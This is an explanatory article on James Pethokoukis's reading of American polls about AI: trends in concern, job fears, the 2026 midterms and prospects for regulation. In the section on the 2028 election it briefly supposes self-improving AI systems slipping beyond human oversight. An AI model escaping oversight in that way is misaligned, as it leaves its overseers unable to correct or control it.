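# James Pethokoukis on American public opinion polling about AI

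## Who Pethokoukis is and what the polls show

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economic policy who argues that the United States needs faster growth and faster technological progress, including in artificial intelligence (AI). He is a senior fellow and holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington. He also edits the AEIdeas blog and hosts AEI's Political Economy podcast, according to Foresight Institute's *James Pethokoukis*. Before joining AEI, he was a Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and, earlier, business editor at US News & World Report, according to Breakthrough Institute's *James Pethokoukis*. He wrote *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), and much of his writing on AI appears in Faster, Please!, a Substack newsletter with a podcast of the same name. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis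 (2026) wrote, "I'm in favor of continued AI progress."

He divides opinion about the future into Up Wing and Down Wing, a division he thinks matters more than left and right. Up Wingers favor economic growth and new technology and accept the disruption that comes with them. Down Wingers would slow or restrict technology to avoid risk and disruption. In OSV's *Are You An Up Wing Thinker?*, a guide made up largely of quotations from his essays, he describes an Up Wing society as a "no pain, no gain" society and the Down Wing outlook as "pessimistic and nostalgic." He says both camps have members in both parties. When Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attacked AI at a conservative conference in September 2025, Pethokoukis (2025) called the speech "thoroughly Down Wing" in *Luddite's lament*. None of the surveys below measures these categories, and a poll respondent who worries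 about AI is not necessarily a Down Winger, since someone can fear losing their job to AI and still want the new medicines it could bring.

Pethokoukis discusses public opinion polls on AI in at least two newsletter posts. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (June 11, 2025), he read an upbeat essay by Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, as an attempt to counter growing anxiety. He guessed that Altman knew of new Pew research in which only 17% of Americans "view AI positively," against 56% of experts. Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan polling organization, had asked more narrowly how AI would affect the country over the next two decades, and the 17% expected a "very" or "somewhat" positive effect. The other 83% were not necessarily pessimists. When Pew asked a similar question about society in February 2026, 44% said the good and bad would be equal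 or that they were not sure.

In the other post, *The axis of US decline* (June 3, 2026), Pethokoukis discussed two polls from Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, and said Up Wingers should find the results "concerning, even demoralizing." By then, support for data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, had fallen sharply in Heatmap's polling. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that voters split evenly in September 2025 on whether they would support one near their home, and that nine months later about seven in ten would strongly oppose it. That last figure looks high, because in a YouGov poll from the same weeks, 60% opposed a local data center either strongly or somewhat. The columnist may have counted people who were only somewhat opposed as strongly opposed.

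Between those two posts, on May 20, 2026, Pethokoukis published *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed*. In it he cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked more than 500 people, including economists and AI professionals, about AI's likely economic effects. He also called new graduates' worry about AI "completely understandable." He has been less forgiving of society at large, complaining in a remark quoted in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* that too many people take it as their "default position" that AI is dangerous. Pew's longest-running question on AI allows a rough check of that remark.

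### Five years of concern and excitement

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest result, from 3,488 adults surveyed from June 22 to 28, 2026, and the results from every earlier year.

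| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Of the 15 points that concern has gained since 2021, 14 came between 2022 and 2023, the period just after ChatGPT's release. Since then the figure has moved within a range of two points, which is about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. News reports tend to give only the two ends of the series, which can make the rise look steady. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for instance, compared the 52% with the 37% of 2021. On balance, most of the new concern came from the middle group, who have mixed feelings. That group shrank by ten points between 2022 and 2023, while excitement lost five. A worried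 "default position" therefore describes Americans fairly well from 2023 on, but in 2021 and 2022 the most common answer was a mixture of concern and excitement.

In 2021, Pew opened the question with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs," which it later dropped. The answer options stayed the same and Pew treats the results as one trend, but the change in wording makes the comparison with 2021 a little less exact than it looks in the table.

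Although national concern has been flat since 2023, it has moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. Young adults used to be by far the least worried Americans, but the share who are more excited than concerned has fallen from a quarter in 2021 to 11% now. In the June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The parties still differ by seven points, but that is less than one might expect and fits Pethokoukis's view that attitudes to technology cut across left and right.

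### Harm, good and the long run

Pew's other main measure is what people predict AI will do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society, 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected equal amounts of each, and 13% were not sure. People were less negative about AI's effect on themselves, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Chatbot use rose from a third in 2024 to 49%, but enthusiasm did not become more widespread. Three in ten said that chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it.

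Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults online from May 4 to 11, 2026, asking whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of both, or more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% chose more harm, 52% chose equal amounts, and 9% chose more good. The trend differs from Pew's. The "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to its 2026 level. In July, Semafor presented the result as Americans turning more negative, which is right for the past year, but the share is no higher than in 2023. Adults under 30 are again the exception, with their "more harm" share rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

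A third series of polls, from Quinnipiac, shows a larger shift. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 38% expected more good than harm (Quinnipiac University, 2025). In March 2026, the split was 55% to 34% among 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Over roughly the same twelve months, Pew's "more concerned" share rose by two points, Gallup's "more harm" share by eight and Quinnipiac's by eleven. General unease, which Pew's series tracks, has leveled off since 2023, but the view that AI does harm has become more common in the past year. The share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over 20 years also rose in Pew's polls, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

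In a survey from May 9 to 11, 2026, the polling firm YouGov, which runs a regular poll with The Economist, found 51% of respondents pessimistic and 25% optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society. Its next poll on the subject ran from May 29 to June 1 and sampled 1,604 adult citizens, according to Weimer (2026) in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. This poll asked separately about AI's effects on the economy and on respondents' own lives. For the economy, 41% expected mostly or entirely negative effects and 17% mostly or entirely positive ones. For their own lives, 37% expected positive effects and 35% negative ones. On many other topics, YouGov has also found that Americans rate their own lives more favorably than those of other Americans.

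That second poll also has the results most favorable to Pethokoukis. YouGov read out statements by AI executives and critics without naming the speakers. Of those polled, 54% agreed that AI will change jobs in the way new technologies always have, which is close to his own historical argument, and 65% agreed that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. People tend to agree with statements that sound appealing, so these figures deserve less weight than results from a question that makes people choose between two sides. Still, they suggest that many worried Americans hold some Up Wing beliefs.

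### What the answer options do to the numbers

Pew's June poll found 52% negative and 9% positive, a ratio of almost six to one. In YouGov's early May poll, the ratio was only two to one, with 51% negative and 25% positive. The negative shares are nearly identical, so the difference comes from the positive shares.

Pew offered a middle option, and 37% chose it. If Pew had left that option out and those respondents had divided evenly, the result would have been roughly 70% concerned to 28% excited, or about two and a half to one. If nearly two thirds of them had leaned toward excitement, the ratio would have matched YouGov's. Only about a quarter of YouGov's respondents fell outside the two main answers, so more of the ambivalent people counted as optimists or pessimists. Pew also asked how people feel about AI in daily life now, while YouGov asked for a forecast about society, so the same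 person could be both concerned and optimistic. Ratios also exaggerate differences when one side is very small. Two more percentage points of excitement would lower Pew's ratio from nearly six to one to below five to one.

Gallup and Quinnipiac are easier to compare, because both asked about harm and good within two months of each other. Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer, and 39% chose harm while 9% chose good, a ratio of more than four to one. Quinnipiac reported a two-way split of 55% for harm and 34% for good, or about 1.6 to one. Some of the difference between these ratios may come from the telephone interviews or from Quinnipiac's focus on daily life. But 52% of Gallup's sample chose the middle answer, so the answer options must account for most of the difference.

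A "not sure" option can create a false trend in polling. YouGov found 71% saying AI was moving too fast in early May and 65% three weeks later, but Americans had not calmed down. The three answers (too fast, about right, too slow) add up to 100% in the first poll and 88% in the second. Excluding the people who gave none of the three raises the later figure to 74%. The same calculation for Pew's February question on pace, where 63% said "too quickly" and 16% were unsure, gives 75%.

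Questions about extinction produce the widest spread. Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival," and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. YouGov had asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental work, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about a possibility without believing it certain, but quoting only one can make the public look either terrified or relaxed.

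The sensible test is therefore whether any reasonable wording reverses the result. Our World in Data, a research site at Oxford, published such a test in November 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from that year: the Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac polls above, one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320 adults, June 16 to July 19) and one by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post (2,545 adults, October 9 to 13). Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Strong views were also more often negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good."

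Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out polls from online panels that anyone can join. His reason was that in one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew's randomly recruited panel put the figure at 3%. YouGov's polls would not have qualified, because it invites visitors to its website to sign up for its panel. Its results point in the same direction as the other five, so their direction is more reliable than the exact size of the gaps they show.

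### Americans beside other countries

In 2025, Pew put its question about concern and excitement to people in 25 countries, and Americans were the most worried, according to midian182's TechSpot article, *The US is the country most worried about AI, Pew survey finds*. That year, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% of people in the median country. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) also note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the other 24 countries.

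Worried people still outnumbered excited ones in most of the countries, though the middle answer was the most common, with a median of a little over 40%. People elsewhere seem rather like Americans in 2021 and 2022, more ambivalent than afraid. People in many of those countries can use the same chatbots as Americans, so Americans' extra worry probably has sources beyond the technology itself.

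## Why he thinks Americans are worried

Pethokoukis attributes American worry about AI mainly to fear of losing work. He thinks people can easily picture a machine doing an existing job but struggle to picture the jobs that will follow, and he regards many forecasts of mass unemployment as closer to fiction than to economics. He also thinks too much of society presumes AI is dangerous. Other writers put more of the blame on the AI industry, and many Americans give reasons for their worry that have little to do with jobs.

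### Jobs that people can and cannot picture

Pethokoukis gives the core of his explanation in Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*, which discusses polls from April to June 2023 and so dates from mid-2023 or soon after. He told the magazine that people have always found it easier to imagine machines automating existing jobs than making workers more productive or creating new kinds of work. His complaint about society's "default position" comes from the same article.

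The claim about jobs has two premises: people can see which jobs a machine threatens but not which ones it will create, and they judge a new technology by the effects they can picture. If both are true, the public will overestimate the job losses from any major technology. Both are plausible, but they describe a permanent bias, so they don't by themselves explain why fear of automation comes and goes.

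In *The AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2024) wrote that the 2010s brought the biggest revival of fears about automation since probably the 1960s. Unemployment fell slowly after the global financial crisis, while striking new technology arrived, including smartphone apps and software that could learn from data. Together, these made it tempting to conclude that robots were taking the jobs. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Andrew Yang, who called for a universal basic income when he ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, warned in 2018 that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years. When Pethokoukis wrote, in April 2024, unemployment was near its lowest in decades.

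Fear of job loss is common now. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and 30% worried about their own jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported that people expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs, based on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults by the polling company CivicScience. So many Americans already accept Pethokoukis's premise that AI will bring growth.

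### Why he thinks the fear is exaggerated

In *The End of Work?*, an AEI essay from February 22, 2026, Pethokoukis explains why he expects AI to change jobs more than it destroys them. He argues that a job is a bundle of tasks, so a law firm cannot dismiss its lawyers just because an AI can draft a good legal brief. Lawyers also exercise judgment, win clients' trust and take responsibility for decisions. Large organizations are also slow to adopt new tools, because security and legal teams have to review them, managers have to approve budgets, and thousands of employees need training.

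He also argues that technology creates work nobody can foresee. He cites a finding by the economist David Autor and co-authors that roughly 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He adds that over the past 30 to 40 years, digital technology has created or enabled more than 6 million computer-related jobs and another 8 to 9 million in fields such as e-commerce. These figures are good evidence that an economy can replace lost jobs over several decades. But a worried worker would also want to know whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, and how long they waited, which the figures do not show.

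### The 1960s comparison

In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, Pethokoukis (2026) likened current fears about automation to an earlier scare. He wrote on November 2 that the country once again has low unemployment and "spiking fears about automation," and that people who worry may be able to learn from history.

The earlier scare began in a recession. US unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed automation (Conversable Economist, 2014). TIME magazine ran an article on "The Automation Jobless" in February 1961, though it admitted that nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the slump. In 1962 President Kennedy called full employment the major domestic challenge of the decade at a time when automation was "replacing men" (The Washington Times, 2026). By the mid-1960s the press and the public were in an "automation panic,"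 according to the historian Andrew Meade McGee in *Confronting Automation*. People feared for office jobs too, because computers seemed able to do secretarial work and even to replace the oversight of white-collar managers. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes a 1964 warning about "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that would need less and less human labor.

Mass unemployment did not follow. On the eve of the Great Recession, unemployment was no higher than 5%, even counting people who had given up looking for work. According to Brookings, median household income rose by about 75% between 1964 and 2007. Women's median earnings more than doubled after 1969, but men's rose by only about a third over the whole period, mostly in the 1960s. A man starting work in 1969 therefore had some reason to worry about his wages, whether or not automation was the cause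 of their slow growth.

This history fits only part of the explanation Pethokoukis gave in 2024. The scares of 1961 and the 2010s both combined high unemployment with a new technology. But the 1961 panic continued into a period of what McGee calls "remarkable economic prosperity," and Pethokoukis says today's fear is rising while unemployment is low. So a weak job market is not necessary for such fear. The technology itself, and what people hear about it, must account for most of the present fear.

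### If AI can do most mental work

The two periods differ most in what the machines can do. ENIAC, the first computer, could store only 20 ten-digit numbers when it appeared in 1946, and there were about 16,000 computers by the mid-1960s, according to The American Interest (2020). The alarmists of that time were predicting the effects of machines that did not yet exist, so their mistake is weak evidence about what happens once such machines do exist.

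In past waves of automation, machines took over some tasks and people moved to others that machines could not do. If AI could do most mental work, it could also take on many new tasks as soon as companies invented them, so new occupations might not create jobs for people. Pethokoukis may be right that demand for legal advice or software will rise as prices fall, but companies could meet it with more computing instead of more staff.

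In his February essay, Pethokoukis considers an even more extreme case, in which humanoid robots become near-perfect substitutes for both office and manual workers. He argues that offices and factories would not necessarily empty, because people pay more for human attention as they get richer, as when they choose live music over recordings. Some might also choose to work less. Both arguments depend on who receives the income. Displaced office workers could crowd into caring and personal services and push down pay there, and few people can afford to work less unless some of the new wealth reaches them. Pethokoukis also writes that it would be politically destabilizing if millions of people suddenly became "economically unnecessary."

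He also quotes Ben Jones, a growth economist who doubts that AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year, partly because people whose skills and property were about to become worthless would try to block it. This is an odd argument for an Up Winger to borrow, because it implies that public resistance would help keep disruption at a bearable pace.

His own forecast is milder. In *AI and Jobs*, Pethokoukis (2026) predicted on October 13 that AI would disrupt the labor market if it proves to be an important general-purpose technology, one that affects most industries, as electricity did. But he thought the disruption could happen within the "dynamic, churning labor market that's familiar to workers," where people regularly lose and find jobs.

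Two weeks earlier, in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs*, Pethokoukis (2026) had urged "extreme skepticism" toward forecasts that ignore real-world constraints and bottlenecks. Yang's prediction about truck drivers is a good example, although the fear has outlasted the prediction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running the interstate around the clock. Office work may have fewer bottlenecks than trucking, since software needs no new vehicles or road rules.

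In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. The history Pethokoukis relies on is mostly about job creation. It is a weaker guide to how fast AI will improve, and if AI improved fast enough, job losses could exceed even strong job creation.

So far the labor market looks closer to his forecast than to mass unemployment. Brookings reported that the Budget Lab at Yale had found steady shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI since ChatGPT's release. A later Brookings review described mixed findings. One study found that unemployment rose less in occupations with more exposure to AI, while another found that job postings fell more in those occupations, though the fall began in 2022. A third found that exposure made little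 difference to the employment of older workers, which suggests that any early losses fall on the young. These studies cover only the AI systems that existed at the time, so they cannot show what would happen if AI took on most mental work.

### Warnings from the industry

Pethokoukis partly blames the people building AI. In the February essay, he writes that predictions of white-collar ruin have become "a dystopian genre unto themselves," and he attributes some of them to chief executives "eager for new investment and high valuations." He implies that executives exaggerate because they gain when investors believe AI will transform everything, and that workers hear the same forecasts as threats.

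The Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, agrees about the motive and makes it his leading explanation. He cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks companies promoted such forecasts to impress Wall Street and scare businesses into adopting AI, and only later realized that the public was listening too. He adds that people feel employers and products such as Google's search engine are forcing AI on them, and that data centers make its drawbacks visible. He also says the public had already lost trust in technology companies and resents the billionaires who run them.

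Pethokoukis and Krugman disagree about whether the reaction is normal. Pethokoukis treats it as the latest case of an old pattern. Krugman calls it "special" and points to earlier Pew surveys. In 1999, Americans had very positive views of computers and technology, and in 2015, when social media was still fairly new, 71% said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% said a negative one. By 2022 that goodwill had gone. These results are strong evidence that Americans don't always presume new technology is dangerous, but weaker evidence against Pethokoukis's claim about jobs, since a person can enjoy the internet and still fear automation.

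Science fiction is a less convincing explanation. In the Reason article, the reporter blames films such as *The Terminator*, but Pethokoukis blames neither films nor the press in his February essay. In a 2022 survey by the software company Tidio, which Reason cites, 52% named AI taking over the world as the least important worry about AI, and only 5% named job loss as the least important. By May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilization. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The questions differ too much to form a trend, but *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and cannot explain a fear that grew after 2022. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it are more likely causes.

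### A public that expects little change by 2030

Few Americans seem to have taken the most dramatic forecasts literally. In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, Pethokoukis (2026) cited a spring 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters," people unusually good at predicting events. About 80% of each group expected the end of 2030 to be much the same as 2026. Pethokoukis commented that "lots of us will be surprised" if AI does change everything.

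Most of the public cannot have been expecting 20% unemployment by 2030, the worst of Amodei's range, because a country with that much unemployment would look very different from the United States of 2026. Both worried citizens and hopeful experts expect a fairly ordinary 2030. They disagree about whether AI's effects will be good, and different views about the speed of change don't seem to explain the gap.

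The worry can still be reasonable given the survey's results. The 71% of Americans who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs were thinking about the next 20 years, and someone can expect little change by 2030 but much worse conditions by 2045. People also have good reason to worry about outcomes they think unlikely if the damage would be severe. But four fifths of the public expect the next few years to look familiar, so "panic" is a poor description of their mood.

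### The reasons people give Pew

When Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, their most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, according to a summary of the report on the website jc-aiwiki. They gave this reason more often than job loss. In the same report, published in September 2025, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. Just over half of adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively.

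Pethokoukis's arguments about employment do not address this concern. Even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed, people could still lose the habit of thinking for themselves or spend less time with each other.

Job loss ranks higher or lower in other polls depending on the question. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. That poll also asked about data centers and energy bills, which probably made people think about electricity. Job loss is clearly one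 of the main worries, but the polls do not establish that it is the biggest.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Some of the best-known poll results fit every explanation of Americans' worry. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, but a visible new technology, executives' warnings and calls for a pause in AI development all came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Rising pessimism about jobs doesn't help choose between the explanations either, because Pethokoukis and Krugman both predict it.

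Asia Times (2025) reports that a 2024 Ipsos poll found no country both more nervous and less excited about AI than the United States, and that people in South Korea and Singapore are far less fearful. Koreans presumably find it just as hard as Americans to picture jobs that do not exist yet, and they can read the same forecasts from AI executives. Those causes do not explain why Americans worry more, though they may explain why people worry at all. Distrust of technology companies or a specifically American loss of faith in progress could explain the difference.

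Loss of faith in progress fits the polls less well, because many Americans expect a lot from AI. Weimer reported that 61% believed AI has a strong capacity to relieve suffering and open new possibilities. YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, and also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

Two other surveys partly support Pethokoukis. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, found that age, income, party and industry had little influence on workers' views of AI. In EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a combination of pessimistic beliefs predicted fear much better, as one would expect if outlook matters more than left and right. But pessimistic beliefs and fear of AI may be nearly the same thing. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*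 (2026), 57% of Americans said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up, which resembles his description of the Down Wing outlook. But 79% also worried that the government had no plan to manage the displacement of entire industries, and the firm concluded that voters see AI as a new tool for an elite that has already rigged the economy.

That conclusion is closer to Krugman's account, as are Pew's findings on trust. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that the public trusts neither companies nor the government to govern AI, and added that experts share this view. Someone who distrusts the people in charge of AI might still welcome the technology under different control, so distrust differs from the general presumption of danger that Pethokoukis described to Reason.

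## What he thinks the worry means for elections and regulation

Pethokoukis expected living costs to matter more than AI in the 2026 midterm elections, and he doubted that Washington would do much to slow the technology. A person can dislike AI and want the government to regulate it, but still vote on the price of groceries. Polls can separately measure attitudes to AI, support for regulation, and salience, which is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. He was right about the midterms, but his doubt about Washington looks less justified, and by August 2026 he had begun to question it himself.

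### Living costs and the 2026 midterms

Pethokoukis made his forecast in the title of a piece, *Affordability, Not AI, Is Most Likely to Be the Big 2026 Election Issue*, which AEI published on September 11, 2026. Surveys of voters' priorities support it. In late 2025, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll asked people to name one or more of the country's most important issues in their own words. Prices and affordability were named by 36%, and the economy and jobs by 29%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's job is to stay focused on the economy* (2025). The Argument's *Democrats' magic word* reports a survey in which 60% placed the cost of living among their two most important issues. R Street Institute's *AI can help address America's affordability crisis* reports that 40% of voters rank it first. The percentages vary because the questions differ, but living costs rank first each time.

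On the day before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. AI was also missing from Gallup's list of the most important issues when McGuire looked at it for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The Coming AI Backlash*. But Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports Blue Rose Research polling in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. These results are compatible, since an issue can rank above abortion and still be far behind prices.

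Still, "affordability" and "AI" overlap as answers. Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* treats electricity rates as part of the affordability problem and discusses them alongside data centers. A voter who blames a data center for a higher power bill would probably name the cost of living as the main issue, which a pollster would count as affordability. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* expected AI to become a "kitchen-table issue" through prices and jobs. So surveys of priorities probably understate AI's part in the election, though nobody has measured by how much.

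AI mattered most where people could see it being built. EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. Shuting Pomerleau, an energy policy analyst whose interview appears in Pethokoukis's *FP! Week In Review #42*, called opposition to data centers one of the biggest pieces of misinformation. She may be right that some of the opponents' claims are false, but not wanting a large industrial building nearby is a preference that better information about construction jobs would not necessarily change.

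The results bear out his forecast. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the AI policy publication Transformer (November 2026). The article also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

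Low salience in one election is therefore a poor guide to what Congress will do. Voters may choose a candidate because of grocery prices, but the winner also votes on everything else. When few people base their vote on an issue, politicians face little pressure to act and little risk if they do, and organized groups have more influence over them. Pethokoukis had seen the industry's influence work in his favor. In *FP! Week In Review #38*, he listed among "Up Wing Things" a Financial Times story about a Big Tech critic who lost a House race in New York as the AI lobby used its political power. The November results suggest that this race was not typical.

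### Why he expects 2028 to be different

In his newsletter in February 2026, Pethokoukis wrote that AI would be the central issue of the 2028 presidential election if it automated most office tasks within 18 months, or if there was a growing sense that self-improving systems were slipping beyond human oversight. His one exception was a war with China over Taiwan. Even without either development, he thought America's technological future would be "inescapable" in the campaign, and that the debate would go well beyond data centers' use of power and water.

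McGuire goes further and predicts flatly that AI policy will be the most important issue in 2028. He concedes that this probably sounds absurd to most Americans, since AI was "a total nonfactor" in 2024, but he argues that disruption is coming sooner than they think. AI's move from no role in 2024 to a minor one in 2026 fits both forecasts. It is weak evidence that AI will become the top issue, because AI would have to overtake living costs and has not come close. Pethokoukis's conditional forecast is easier to defend, and its condition gives readers something to watch for.

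### What he fears from a pessimistic public

His deeper fear is how the public will react when something goes wrong. In *How AI anxiety threatens a new age of progress*, written after a Chinese cyberattack that used a coding tool made by Anthropic, he argues that modern technologies depend as much on public consent, which he calls a "social licence," as on good engineering. Accidents are certain to happen, and he thinks a pessimistic society responds by withdrawing the licence, while an optimistic one learns from them and keeps building.

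His example is nuclear power. He describes America's retreat from it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania as the response of a "technophobic" country. The example partly supports him, since one accident can harden opinion against a whole industry, but fear was not the only cause. Jessica Lovering, a nuclear expert he interviewed, also blamed the industry for growing too fast and deregulation for making large projects hard to finance, according to the unofficial notes in Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*.

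If he is right, polls taken before a disaster will miss most of the danger. People who now rank AI far below groceries among their concerns could rank it first afterward, and their existing distrust would determine what they asked for.

Something like this happened on a small scale in spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, alarmed Vice President JD Vance enough that he summoned the heads of AI companies to discuss the defenses of small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. The administration, which had promised to clear the way for AI, began to consider formal oversight. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) accepted that Mythos had changed the political debate, whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated its abilities. But he denied that it had changed "the right answer," and he responded "Yikes" to the idea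 of an approval process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines.

### Will Washington slow AI down?

On August 2, 2026, Pethokoukis gave five reasons for his long-standing doubt that government would do much to delay AI: the effort to regulate social media, AI's very large potential benefits, the polarization of the parties, the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort, and US competition with China. He did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down without government in the lead.

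Polarization is the weakest of the five. Democrats and Republicans are only seven points apart in Pew's latest measure of concern, and Josh Hawley, the Republican senator whose speech Pethokoukis attacked, has found Democratic co-sponsors for his AI bills. General worry about AI doesn't stop members of Congress from disagreeing about what a law should contain.

His view that careful governance was beyond the administration also needs a qualification. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, even though a June executive order had asked only for voluntary access to new models before release. This was hardly careful governance,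 but it did delay two frontier models by several weeks, and Pethokoukis listed news of the partial reversal among his "Up Wing Things."

In the same August post, he asked whether a deliberate slowdown might come after all. He pointed to chief executives' warnings, the backlash against data centers, a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and a letter in which more than a thousand people in the industry asked Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier." The letter is relevant to his point about companies because a firm that fears losing ground to its rivals might accept a limit that binds all of them. He also suggested, as only a theory worth considering, that forecasters had already allowed for a slowdown. That would explain why their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, kept moving later.

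### Hawley and the call for a permanent ban

In September 2025, Pethokoukis replied to Hawley, a politician who shares the public's worry about AI. Hawley had lamented in a 2019 op-ed that American innovation had declined from the Moon landing to smartphones and social media, and had called for a return to dreams of curing diseases and reaching the stars. Pethokoukis answered that American technology companies had since restored the country's ability to reach space, developed a vaccine against the pandemic and built AI models that might help with everything on Hawley's list. Yet Hawley, in Pethokoukis's paraphrase, was now describing AI as mostly a plot by Silicon Valley elites to displace workers and create a society ruled by enhanced humans.

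The reply exposes a tension in Hawley's position, but it is less effective against his point about workers, because a technology can cure diseases and still put people out of work. His point about workers is also the part of the speech closest to public opinion, since many Americans tell pollsters that they expect fewer jobs. The fear of a caste of genetically modified rulers is Hawley's own. Hawley's remedies include banning driverless cars to protect unionized truck drivers and requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department before release, for possible nationalization.

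A year later, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence had reached the abundance movement, which wants to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. The movement is much closer to his own side, and his newsletter greets its readers as fellow "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers." He called such demands "inevitable" and attributed them to people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy.

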